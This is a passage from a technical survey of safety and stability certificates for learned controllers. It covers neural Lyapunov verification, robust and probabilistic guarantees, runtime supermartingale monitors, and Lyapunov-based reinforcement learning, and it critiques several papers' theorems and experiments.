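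Counterexample training penalises violations at individual states, so it may produce networks that satisfy the condition but are hard to verify. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues instead penalise the verifier's bounds over small boxes of states. For a planar quadrotor that receives only partial measurements, this cut verification time by a factor of more than 11 and produced a certified region with 164 times the volume of the one from counterexample training. In six dimensions, for example, such a region is only about 2.3 times as wide in each direction.

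### How large a system can be

Two results from 2024 appear in this table as history. Yarbrough and colleagues reran both tools in 2026.

| System | State variables | Method | What the check covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Fossil, 2024 (history) | Whole box | 703 s |
| Same pendulum | 2 | LyZNet, 2024 (history) | Region found by the tool | 318 s |
| Same pendulum | 2 | Yarbrough and colleagues | Whole box | 11 s |
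| Pendulum, different model | 2 | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Sublevel set, average area 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum with disturbances | 2 | Wei and colleagues | Sublevel set, 72% of the box | 1 s |
| Arm with two joints | 4 | Yarbrough and colleagues | Whole box | 53 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Wei and colleagues | Sublevel set | 8.5 min |
| Industrial robot arm | 8 | Wei and colleagues | Sublevel set | 9.5 h |
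| Epidemic model, no policy | 10 | Yarbrough and colleagues | Whole box | 77 s |

The times are only roughly comparable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's time includes training, while Wei and colleagues' times cover only verification and were measured on a graphics processor. Yarbrough and colleagues used a 64-core server, and their networks differed in size from those of the older tools.

The largest system in the table with a learned policy is the industrial robot arm, which has eight state variables. But the number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The two-joint arm has less than half as many variables as the epidemic model, which has ten, yet it took about 40 times as long. The epidemic model's equations contain only simple products, and its V has 107 flat pieces. The two-joint arm's equations contain sines, cosines and a policy with four layers of 64 neurons, and its V has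 3,010 pieces.

The number of variables is still the main limit. Cutting each side of a box into ten gives 100 pieces for two variables and 100 million for eight. Wei and colleagues use the gradient of V at the centre of each piece and a bound on its curvature to reduce the number of pieces, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In their worst-case formulas for a smooth function of eight variables, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the number of pieces by 10,000 with the gradient and curvature bound, and by 100 million without them.

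Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the decrease condition for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, even when the network is already known to be positive. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Better software can make many systems tractable, but humanoid robots have far more variables than the industrial arm. Yun and colleagues avoided this kind of search for their ten-variable quadrotor by simulating its backup policy during flight.

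### Certificates for imperfect models

Except for those of Wei and colleagues, all the certificates so far assume that the model's equations are exact. A robust certificate requires V to fall even when the next state differs somewhat from the model's prediction. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents an early neural version for uncertain models and tests it in simulation.

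Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, formally verify a neural certificate V for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. V must be at most β at every starting state and at least α, a higher value, at every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V must drop by at least a fixed amount in the next step. The system then never enters an unsafe state and reaches the goal within a limited number of steps, as in Perkins and Barto's descent theorem. In the robust version, V must drop by that amount for every possible next state within a distance δ of the predicted one.

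The steepness of V links the ordinary condition to the robust one. Suppose V drops by at least ε under the exact model and changes by at most L per unit of distance. An error of size δ can then raise V by at most Lδ, so the guaranteed drop is still ε − Lδ. This is positive if

δ < ε/L

For the pendulum in their tests, ε is 0.005. One version of training limits the steepness of the network to 3, which becomes about 4.2 when δ limits the error in each variable separately. The formula's guarantee then holds for errors up to 0.0012. A verifier that checks the robust condition directly certifies errors up to 0.0084, seven times as much. The direct check is also more reliable here because Wang and colleagues set V by hand to a fixed high value in unsafe states, and the limit on the network's steepness doesn't cover the resulting jump in V.

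The experiments compared four training methods on the pendulum and on a docking task with four variables. The success rates come from simulations in which an attack algorithm chose the error at each step to make V as high as it could.

| Training | Pendulum: certified error | Pendulum: success at error 0.01 | Docking: certified error | Docking: success at error 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% |
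| Limit on steepness | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% |
| Larger required drop | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% |
| Training on attacks | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% |

Limiting steepness raised the certified error 5.6-fold for the pendulum and 1.8-fold for docking. Training on attacks gave the best success rate on the pendulum, but it did little better than standard training in the docking test, where the errors were three times as large as during training.

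With random errors of up to 0.05, every controller succeeded in every simulation. Yet the pendulum controller from standard training failed in 61% of runs under deliberately chosen errors a fifth as large. Random testing is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which is what a certificate covers.

Wei and colleagues allow the error bound to vary with the state. If e(x) limits the error in the rate at which the state changes, V must fall even after adding the greatest increase that the error could cause:

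∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + |∇V(x)| e(x) < 0

If V falls at a rate of 0.5 under the model and the slope of V has size 2, the condition tolerates model errors below 0.25. Persistent errors can keep the state from settling at the target, so the theorem proves only that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target and stays there. For a pendulum with unmodelled friction and a fluctuating torque, the certified regions covered 72% to 75% of the box, compared with 29% for Neural Lyapunov Control, the 2019 method.

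### The model and the machine

All of these proofs apply to a set of equations, which may not match the physical machine. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum model shows how large the difference can be. The model moves forward in steps of 0.05 seconds and uses the speed at the start of each step to update the angle. At full torque the motor accelerates the rod by 160 radians per second squared, so a real rod would turn about ½ × 160 × 0.05² = 0.2 radians (11 degrees) further in one step than the model predicts. That is more than 20 times the error that Wang and colleagues certified for their own pendulum. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's certificate is correct for the stepped equations, but applying it to a physical pendulum would require further analysis.

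The objection applies equally to simulation, since a simulator also runs on equations and tests only some of the starting states. A verified certificate rules out one important source of failure, unexpected behavior by the learned policy in a state that nobody sampled. It can't rule out failures caused by a worn bearing or a slow motor unless their effects fall within the error that the certificate allows. Wang and colleagues also leave errors in observations and in the controller's output to future work. A faulty sensor can make the policy choose the wrong action, and the resulting error in the next state may be much larger than δ.

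With robust certificates, the objection therefore becomes a matter of measuring how far the machine can depart from the model at any state in the region. Wei and colleagues say that their guarantee is exactly as certain as the bound on this error, so if the bound holds with 95% confidence, the guarantee does too. They treat finding the bound as a separate problem, and when the dynamics are unknown, the bound has to come from data.

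## Statistical guarantees when the dynamics are unknown

Without an exact model, a learner can test the decrease condition only by trying actions at the states it visits, and those actions may be dangerous. A proof that uses these trials to certify a whole region must assume something about how the dynamics vary between states, and its conclusion usually holds only with a certain probability.

### Error bands from a Gaussian process

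Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a rough model h and treat its error g as unknown:

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

They estimate g with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at untried points from measurements at other points. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and grows with distance from them. The true next state should then lie within βσ of the predicted one, where the multiplier β sets the width of the error band. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

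V(x′) ≤ V(predicted next state) + Lβσ

The method tests the decrease condition against this worst case.

Suppose V = |x|, so L is 1. From x = 1, the model predicts a next state of 0.6 with σ = 0.2, and β is 2. The worst case is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so V might not fall, and the state fails the test. After more measurements nearby, σ drops to 0.1. The worst case is now 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so V falls even in the worst case, and the state passes.

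A computer can run this test only at finitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test the points of a grid and add a margin to cover the states in between. If the change in V over one step varies by at most 3 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, the margin is 0.03. The worst case at x = 1 must then be below 0.97, so 0.8 still passes. Close to the target, V is smaller than the margin and no grid point can pass, so stability there must be ensured another way, such as with a policy already known to work near the target.

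Learning repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy, using the current model.
2. Find the largest sublevel set of V in which every grid point passes the test.
3. Among the states and actions that are sure to keep the system in this set, try the one with the widest error band.
4. Add the measurement to the model, which narrows the band.

As the band narrows, more grid points pass and the certified set can grow. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) relies on the same mechanism.

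The safety theorem assumes that

- the designer supplies V and an initial policy that stabilises a small region around the target;
- the dynamics and the policy are continuous, with known limits on how steeply they vary;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay inside the band at every state, for every action and at every stage of learning.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set then lies inside the true region of attraction. A second theorem, on exploration, shows that after finitely many measurements an idealised version of the method certifies at least as much as a method that starts from the same safe set and is given V(x′) on that set to within a small error.

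Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The rough model understated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. With 50 measurements, the method trained a neural-network policy and certified a much larger region than the initial one. That region lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

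The grid limits the method to small systems, as with the verifiers in the previous section. The theorem measures distance by adding up the absolute differences in all the variables. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, keeping every state within 0.01 of a grid point by this measure takes 40,000 points for two variables and about 1.7 × 10²³ for eight. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

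### How wide the band must be

In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. The theorem requires the band to hold at all states simultaneously. With β = 2, the band holds with high probability at any given state, but the chance that it fails somewhere may be much larger than the chance that it fails at that state.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy samples from each. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the band failed in most sets for some functions and hardly ever for others. A second test applied the same shortcut to one function using SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings it predicts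 to be safe. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

The theoretical β depends on a bound B on the norm of g, a number that measures how large and irregular g is. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β = B + 4s√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s is the noise level and I measures how much the data can reveal about g. The functions in the 2024 experiment had a norm of 10, so this formula would make β greater than 10. Sharper formulas give narrower bands, but they also need B.

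Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that a wrong value causes significant safety violations. They propose a version of SafeOpt whose safety depends only on limits on the function's steepness and on the noise. Engineers can sometimes derive the steepness limit from physics, but it is still an assumption.

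Estimating B from data is hard because a finite sample directly gives only a lower bound. A function can pass smoothly through every measured point and still have a sharp spike in between. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, fit a curve through increasingly dense samples and extrapolate the growth of its norm. Their theory predicts the form of this growth if the function is somewhat smoother than the model requires. The method needs noise-free samples and safe access to the function, which a robot exploring unknown dynamics doesn't have. It also doesn't cover the popular Gaussian kernel. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during learning, with statistical guarantees, and used the method to tune policies on a physical inverted pendulum.

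A learner can also draw many possible dynamics from the Gaussian process and choose actions that are safe under all of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this works if at least one draw is close enough to the true dynamics. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that close, the learner needs 4,603 draws for a 99% chance that at least one is. The paper notes that a formal guarantee can require many draws.

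### When V falls only on average

So far the next state has been fixed but unknown. With random disturbances, the same state and action can lead to different next states, and V may rise by bad luck even under a good policy. The stochastic condition requires V to fall on average:

E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x)

A function that meets this condition along the system's path is a supermartingale. Proving that the system reaches its target requires the function to strictly decrease on average, for example by a fixed amount.

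Suppose the next state is x/2 plus a random push of 0.8x or −0.8x, each with probability 1/2. With V = x², each step multiplies V by either 1.69 or 0.09. The average factor is 0.89, so V meets the condition even though it rises half the time.

Since V can rise, a sublevel set is no longer invariant, but the chance of leaving it is limited. Let V be nonnegative, start at V₀, and stop the system if V ever reaches a level c. V still doesn't rise on average, so its mean value when the system stops is at most V₀. If V reaches c with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least pc to the mean. So pc ≤ V₀, and

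P(V ever reaches c) ≤ V₀/c

This result is Ville's inequality. If V₀ = 1, V has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the system runs. The bound can be exact. For example, if V doubles or drops to zero with equal probability at each step, it reaches 16 from 1 only by doubling four times in a row, which has probability 1/16.

If V is at least β times as high in every unsafe state as in any starting state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/β. (This β is unrelated to the width of the error band.) *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural certificates of this kind, adding a condition that makes the system reach its goal. The budget proofs of Chow and colleagues also use a function that falls on average, but they bound expected harm rather than the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Abate, Contro and colleagues prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale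 Certificates* (2026) that a successful policy's value function can supply a supermartingale if the reward is suitable. They tested this only on finite grid worlds.

### Verified probabilities of reaching the target

Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, apply the bound to continuous-time systems whose equations and noise are known. For one variable that drifts at the rate f and receives random disturbances of size s, the average rate of change of V is

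V′f + ½s²V″

The second term is positive wherever V curves upwards, so noise makes a bowl-shaped V harder to reduce. If the average rate is negative throughout the sublevel set below c, except at the target, then the state stays in the set and converges to the target with probability at least 1 − V₀/c. The theorem requires the noise to vanish at the target, so it does not apply to a machine that vibrates even at rest.

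Su and colleagues tested the method on a noisy Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system. They verified a quadratic V up to c = 2.3151. From the state (0.5, 0), V is about 0.56, so the probability of convergence is at least 76%. From (1, 0), V is about 2.24 and the guaranteed probability is only 3%. Both states lie in the certified set, so membership alone does not guarantee a high probability of convergence.

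A neural certificate W covers a larger area but can fail close to the target, so Su and colleagues combine it with the quadratic one. The system first has to reach an inner set where V ≤ c₁ without leaving the outer set where W < b. It then has to converge without V reaching c₂. The probability of both is at least

(1 − W₀/b)(1 − c₁/c₂)

With W₀/b = 0.2 and c₁/c₂ = 0.1, the probability is at least 72%. The solver dReal verified the neural certificate over a larger region than either the quadratic function or a polynomial one. Noise can also help the oscillator converge. More than 10% of 10,000 simulated noisy paths converged from a starting point where the noise-free oscillator would not.

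### A stability test from sampled trajectories

Su and colleagues' method requires the equations of the system's dynamics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prove stability without these equations by testing a single average over recorded trajectories. They aim for mean square stability, meaning that the average squared distance from the target tends to zero.

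Let c(x) be the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum C, and let L(x) be a Lyapunov candidate that never exceeds α₂c(x). From M independent trajectories of T steps each, Han and colleagues compute the average of

L(x′) − L(x) + α₃c(x)

and require it to be at most −ε, for positive constants α₃ and ε. They assume that the starting states cover a neighbourhood of the target and that the distribution of states settles into a single long-run pattern at a known minimum speed, described by a constant γ between 0 and 1. The system is then stable with probability at least

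1 − exp(−2M(d/b)²)

where b = (2α₂ + α₃)C, and d is what remains of ε after a deduction for the finite length of the trajectories. If d/b is 0.1, about 150 trajectories give 95% confidence and 231 give 99%. If d/b is 0.01, 95% takes about 15,000.

However, no data can meet the theorem's conditions as published. When the drops in L are summed along one trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, so the total drop is at most the starting value of L. That value is at most α₂C, so the average drop per step, and therefore ε, is at most α₂C/T. But the theorem also requires ε to be at least (α₂ + α₃)C × T^γ/T, which is always larger.

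Han and colleagues' experiment used C = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005 and T = 250. With these settings and α₂ = 0.01, the lowest value their design allows, the average drop cannot exceed 0.04, but the theorem requires more than 0.06. Longer trajectories would not fix this, because they reduce the possible drop at least as fast as the required one. The algorithm learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart, but the theorem gives no probability of stability for that result.

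### Estimating the worst case from extremes

An average can hide rare violations, so it is safer to estimate the worst case directly. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) does this for systems with known equations, as a substitute for verifiers that cannot handle many variables. It estimates the highest rate of change of V in a region outside a small verified neighbourhood of the target, to judge whether it is negative.

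Their program starts many searches at random states. Each search climbs towards states where V falls most slowly, with random jitter to help it escape from local peaks. The program groups the results into blocks and keeps the highest value in each. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed and, under certain conditions, gives them a finite upper limit:

limit = m + s/k

The program fits the location m, scale s and shape k to the data. For example, if m = −0.5, s = 0.1 and k = 0.25, the limit is −0.1. The program then resamples the blocks to find an upper confidence bound on the limit. It accepts the region if this bound is negative and the fitted distribution matches the data.

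The theory assumes that the blocks are large, that the searches have run long enough to represent the whole region, and that the highest peak has a regular shape, not a plateau. If every search misses a narrow peak where V rises, the remaining data may still fit the distribution well and give a confident but wrong answer. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a conditional certificate.

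On the Van der Pol oscillator without noise, the method certified 83% of the true region of attraction at 99% confidence. An exact algebraic method certified 95% with the same V. With a V that Zanotta and colleagues trained, the figure was 37%.

The method also accepted a system with 500 variables in under ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The exact methods in the comparison handled at most 20 variables in that time. But the large system was linear, and solving a matrix equation can prove the stability of such a system directly. High dimensions also make the extrapolation sensitive to small errors in k. For a smooth peak inside a 500-dimensional region, the theory predicts k = 2/500 = 0.004, which puts the limit 250 times s above m. A fitted value of 0.005 would put it only 200 times s above m.

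### Three meanings of "with high probability"

A 5% risk of failure can refer to the data used to construct a certificate, to future disturbances or to the choice of starting state. A fleet of 1,000 identical robots with the same policy illustrates the difference.

| What is random | Example | What a 5% risk means for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Berkenkamp and colleagues | One chance in 20 that the certificate is wrong, for all 1,000 robots at once |
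| Future noise | Su and colleagues | About 50 robots fail on average in each round of runs, usually different ones each time |
| The starting state | Long and colleagues' sampled tests | Robots that start in the bad 5% of states fail, and fail again whenever they start there |

The risks also accumulate differently. If each run has an independent 5% chance of failure from noise, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 99.4%. A 5% chance that the data were misleading stays at 5% no matter how many runs follow, but if the data were misleading, the robots may fail repeatedly.

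Some results combine two of these meanings. In Long and colleagues' bound from sampled tests, the 0.03% refers to states, and the 95% confidence refers to the random choice of test states. Zanotta and colleagues' 99.99% refers to the random searches, so it does not mean that 99.99% of starting states are safe.

Guarantees based on Gaussian processes can also treat the dynamics themselves as random. The guarantee then averages over all the machines the designer considered possible before seeing data, and may be weaker for the actual machine. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends bounds for a fixed, unknown machine when safety must be robust. These bounds require the norm B, and the survey describes finding it as a largely unsolved problem.

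### When the machine changes

All these probabilities assume that the deployed system matches the one the data came from or the equations describe. If a robot picks up a heavier tool, a Gaussian process trained on the old data will still give a narrow uncertainty band around predictions that are now wrong. A change in starting states can be just as serious. A policy that fails from 5% of the tested starts will fail every time if users always start it from those states.

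Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, check a certificate while the system runs. Noise can make V rise even when the certificate holds, so their monitor accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that V will change by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. The wealth is then a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the system runs.

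In one example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 on each step and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, as the certificate requires. With one possible stake, each forward step multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.875 and each slip multiplies it by 1.375, so the average factor is 1. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

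Small changes are much harder to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the control signal of a simulated linear system and ran three versions of the monitor 50 times each. When the signal was weakened by 20%, every version raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations depending on the version. When it was weakened by 5%, the certificate was invalid throughout, but the three versions raised alarms in only 12, 16 and 19 of the 50 runs.

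Giving more weight to past observations from nearby states helped when the violation occurred in only part of the state space. In a model of a heated building with an 8% loss of heating, this version detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while the other two never did. An alarm may still come too late to prevent harm, and the monitor does not correct the policy. Giacobbe and colleagues leave how to respond safely to an alarm for future work.

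## Simulation experiments with learned Lyapunov critics

Many researchers use the Lyapunov conditions as a training signal instead of proving that they hold. They train a Lyapunov-like critic alongside the policy and penalise the policy whenever the critic's value does not decrease at a sampled state. The method needs no verifier and often no model, so it can handle systems too large for the proofs above.

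### The Lyapunov actor-critic

Han, Zhang, Wang and Pan introduced the best-known version, the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), in 2020. Its critic L(x, u) estimates the discounted cost of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. The cost c is zero at the target, and might be the squared distance from it. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applied LAC to a tracking task, gives the critic's training target as

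c + γ max L(x′, u′)

where the maximum is over the next action u′. As the system 2x + u showed, a discounted cost can be finite while the state diverges, so an accurate critic need not fall along the closed loop's paths. LAC therefore changes the policy until the critic does fall. Over a batch of recorded transitions, it asks for the average of

L(x′, π(x′)) − L(x, u) + α₃c

to be at most zero, where α₃ is a small positive constant. A multiplier λ sets the price of breaking this condition and adjusts during training, like the price on harm in the Lagrangian method for budgets.

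Suppose L falls by 1 on each of nine transitions and rises by 5 on the tenth, and α₃c is 0.1 throughout. The average is (−9 + 5)/10 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the batch satisfies the constraint and the penalty weight decreases, even though L rose sharply on one transition.

According to *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024), the 2020 theorem proves that the average cost is stable with high probability. But the policy trains on a replay buffer of transitions from earlier policies, against a critic that is still changing. A low penalty on this data does not prove that the final policy satisfies the decrease condition.

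Several variants followed the same pattern. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trains a second network to disturb the system while the policy learns. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) adds barrier conditions and a backup controller for states where the safety and stability conditions conflict. In simulation, its policies committed fewer safety violations than the baselines but did not eliminate them.

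### Learning from old data

POLYC, a 2021 method by Ya-Chien Chang and Sicun Gao, trains a separate Lyapunov network V instead of reusing a cost estimate. It can learn only from the current policy's transitions, because older ones show how V changed under a different policy. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) removes this restriction by making the network L depend on the action as well as the state. For each stored transition from x to x′ under action u, the method compares L(x, u) with L(x′, π(x′)), where π is the current policy. Older transitions remain usable because u is the action that led to x′, and the current policy chooses the action at x′.

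Gill and Constantiescu's loss penalises negative values of L, a nonzero value at the target, and any failure of L to fall at a minimum rate μ. Without μ, a network that outputs zero everywhere would have zero loss but would not prove stability. Including μ, however, keeps the loss above zero at the target, where L cannot fall further. They therefore train with μ and propose checking stability without it, but zero loss on the sampled states would leave the other states unchecked.

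They added the network to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards varied actions, and tested it on a pendulum that sometimes has to swing up. Over ten seeds (independent training runs), the combined method earned more reward and converged in fewer steps than plain SAC, LAC, POLYC and PPO. Its learned function violated the decrease condition least often along simulated paths, but some violations remained.

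On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, Gill and Constantiescu added the network to PPO instead. Over ten seeds, this version reached about the same reward as POLYC in fewer steps, and a slightly higher reward than plain PPO. These results support a gain in sample efficiency, though Gill and Constantiescu show them only as curves and tuned the two new settings by hand. They write that the method "currently lacks theoretical support".

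### Training on several steps at once

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, use sequences of up to 20 steps to aim for exponential stability, in which the distance from the target shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step, up to a constant factor. They label the state k steps into a sequence as good if

|xₖ| ≤ √2 × 0.85^(k/2) × |x₀|

A state that starts at a distance of 1 may first move out to 1.30, but after ten steps it must be within 0.63. Training pushes V at a good state below 0.85ᵏ times its starting value, and V at a bad state above that level. It then rewards the policy for sequences in which V falls faster than this schedule and penalizes it for slower ones.

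Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five seeds on six tasks, then tested the best of its five policies from 100 fixed starting states. The table gives the share of starts from which the state came within 0.01 of the target.

| Task | MSACL | SAC | LAC | PPO | POLYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 98% | 74% | 78% | 0% | 69% |
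| Ducted fan | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Arm with two joints | 100% | 67% | 100% | 48% | 60% |
| Car following a path | 99% | 85% | 17% | 85% | 90% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Testing only the best policy does not show how often training fails. A policy can also reach the target without settling there. The MSACL quadrotor first came within 0.01 of the target after about 50 steps, but was that close for only 620 of the remaining 950 steps. The best pendulum policy never came within even 0.2 of the target from two of the 100 tested starts, so it did not achieve exponential stability from all of them.

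The role of the Lyapunov function is also uncertain. A batch of 256 sequences, each with 20 steps, contains 5,120 transitions, while SAC's batch contains 256, so some of the gain could come from more data per update. Shortening the sequences to one step lowers the scores to roughly SAC's level or below, but it removes both the Lyapunov terms for later steps and the extra data. A test with long sequences and no Lyapunov terms would separate the two effects.

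Zhang and colleagues also added random disturbances and changed physical properties such as the pendulum's length. In the plotted runs, the policies still brought the state close to the target. A quadrotor trained on a horizontal helix followed a vertical one with an error of about 0.02. These results are evidence of robustness, but they do not show that Lyapunov training caused it, because Zhang and colleagues did not run these tests on the other algorithms. They also state that MSACL has no formal stability guarantee.

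### A Lyapunov function from a linear model

In *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) calculate V before training the policy. They use Koopman theory, which adds functions of the state as extra variables so that nonlinear dynamics become linear. For example, suppose that at each step a becomes 0.5a and b becomes 0.8b + a². The a² term makes the system nonlinear. If we add a third variable z = a², then b becomes 0.8b + z and z becomes 0.25z, so all three updates are linear.

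For most systems, a finite list of extra variables gives only an approximate linear model. Kushwaha and Biron fit one to recorded flights and cart movements, then solve a standard matrix equation for a quadratic V. While SAC trains, this model predicts the next state, and a multiplier penalises the average rise in V over the worst quarter of each batch. A second version, LC-SAC-Mean, averages over the whole batch. A third uses no multiplier and adds the fall in V to the reward.

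The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds, using the best evaluation from each run.

| Task | SAC | LC-SAC | LC-SAC-Mean | V added to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 106 ± 52 | 110 ± 44 | 132 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 113 ± 52 | 116 ± 43 | 141 ± 1 | 137 ± 3 |
| Planar quadrotor, hovering | 124 ± 16 | 113 ± 15 | 116 ± 15 | 67 ± 39 |
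| Planar quadrotor, tracking | 196 ± 11 | 181 ± 14 | 189 ± 7 | 46 ± 41 |
| Full quadrotor, hovering | 166 ± 23 | 151 ± 5 | 146 ± 16 | 12 ± 12 |
| Full quadrotor, tracking | 147 ± 10 | 126 ± 7 | 136 ± 14 | 8 ± 2 |

LC-SAC's return was 8% to 15% below SAC's on every quadrotor task. The constrained versions matched or improved on SAC at stabilisation only on the cart-pole, although the abstract states this result without that restriction.

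The cart-pole gain may come from one bad SAC run, which had a return of 1.7. Four runs at 131.7 and one at 1.7 would have a mean of 105.7 and a standard deviation of 52, almost exactly SAC's result for balancing. LC-SAC also had a collapsed run. If one run in five collapses on average, a set of five runs has a 33% chance of containing no collapse, so five seeds are too few to show that LC-SAC-Mean trains more reliably.

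Kushwaha and Biron conclude from the last column that the multiplier is essential. However, they attribute the result specifically to an automatically chosen weight on V that was too large for the quadrotors and outweighed the task reward, so a smaller weight might have worked.

Their stability theorem covers the linear model, and they acknowledge that extending it to the real dynamics would require analyzing the model's errors. The trained policies do not meet the theorem's premise even for the model, because the measured violations levelled off at about 0.1 on full quadrotor tracking, compared with a tolerance of 0.000001. The experiments also required only that V not rise, which does not by itself prove the asymptotic stability they claim.

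The model fitted to the cart-pole predicted that some deviations would grow by 31% per step without control. Kushwaha and Biron divided its main matrix by 1.31 so that no deviations would grow, which kept the penalty from overwhelming training. But an upright pole does fall over without control, so a decrease in V under the altered model is weaker evidence about the real system.

### Projecting the torques of a robot arm

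*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses a learned Lyapunov function V to filter the torque while the arm moves, because a penalty in training does not block a bad action later. A classical adaptive controller, the Slotine–Li law, supplies most of the torque, and a SAC policy adds a correction. The filter changes the torque as little as possible so that V falls at a rate of at least αV.

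The rate of change of V is a + b · τ, where τ is the vector of joint torques and a and b depend on the state. The condition is therefore b · τ ≤ −a − αV. The calculation is the same as in Chow and colleagues' action correction, except that a learned V replaces predicted harm. If the proposed torques make b · τ exceed the limit by e, the correction has size e/|b|.

The formula breaks down where the torques have little effect on V. With e = 0.1, the correction is 0.1 newton-metres when |b| = 1, but 100 newton-metres when |b| = 0.001. When b is zero, the torques can't make V fall faster, so the stability theorem requires V to fall fast enough without them.

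Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested one trained policy on a simulated two-joint arm, using eight payloads, two levels of friction and five evaluation seeds. With a 0.4 kg payload, near the middle of its effective training range, the policy cut the tracking error by 53% under normal friction and 48% under high friction. It beat the Slotine–Li controller in only three of the 16 conditions. With no payload and normal friction, the policy's error was 22 radians, more than three full turns, compared with 0.5 radians for the Slotine–Li controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this failure partly to the large corrections at small |b|.

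A separate comparison at 0.4 kg suggests that the learned V affected performance. With normal friction, the SAC correction reduced the error by 41% with the learned V, compared with 5% with a hand-designed V or no filter.

The theorem for imperfect models requires an additional safety margin equal to the steepest slope of V times the largest model error. The best results came with this margin switched off, so the theorem does not cover them. A margin of 0.5 made tracking worse than the classical controller's and may still be too small. With the paper's conservative upper bound of 600 on the slope, it covers model errors only up to about 0.0008.

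Another theorem extends the decrease condition from samples to a whole region, but halving its error takes about 4,000 times as much data for the two-joint arm, which has ten state variables, and 137 billion times as much for the larger arm described next, which has 35. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call the theorem's bound vacuous above ten variables.

### A filter that stays active

A policy can need its filter more after further training, as Cirrincione and Fagiolini found on a simulated Franka Panda, an industrial arm with seven joints. When they trained V and the policy from scratch, the filter changed 36% of actions by the end. It changed about 70% each time they resumed from an earlier checkpoint under one of nine other rewards or test conditions, and 71% when they returned to the reward used from scratch.

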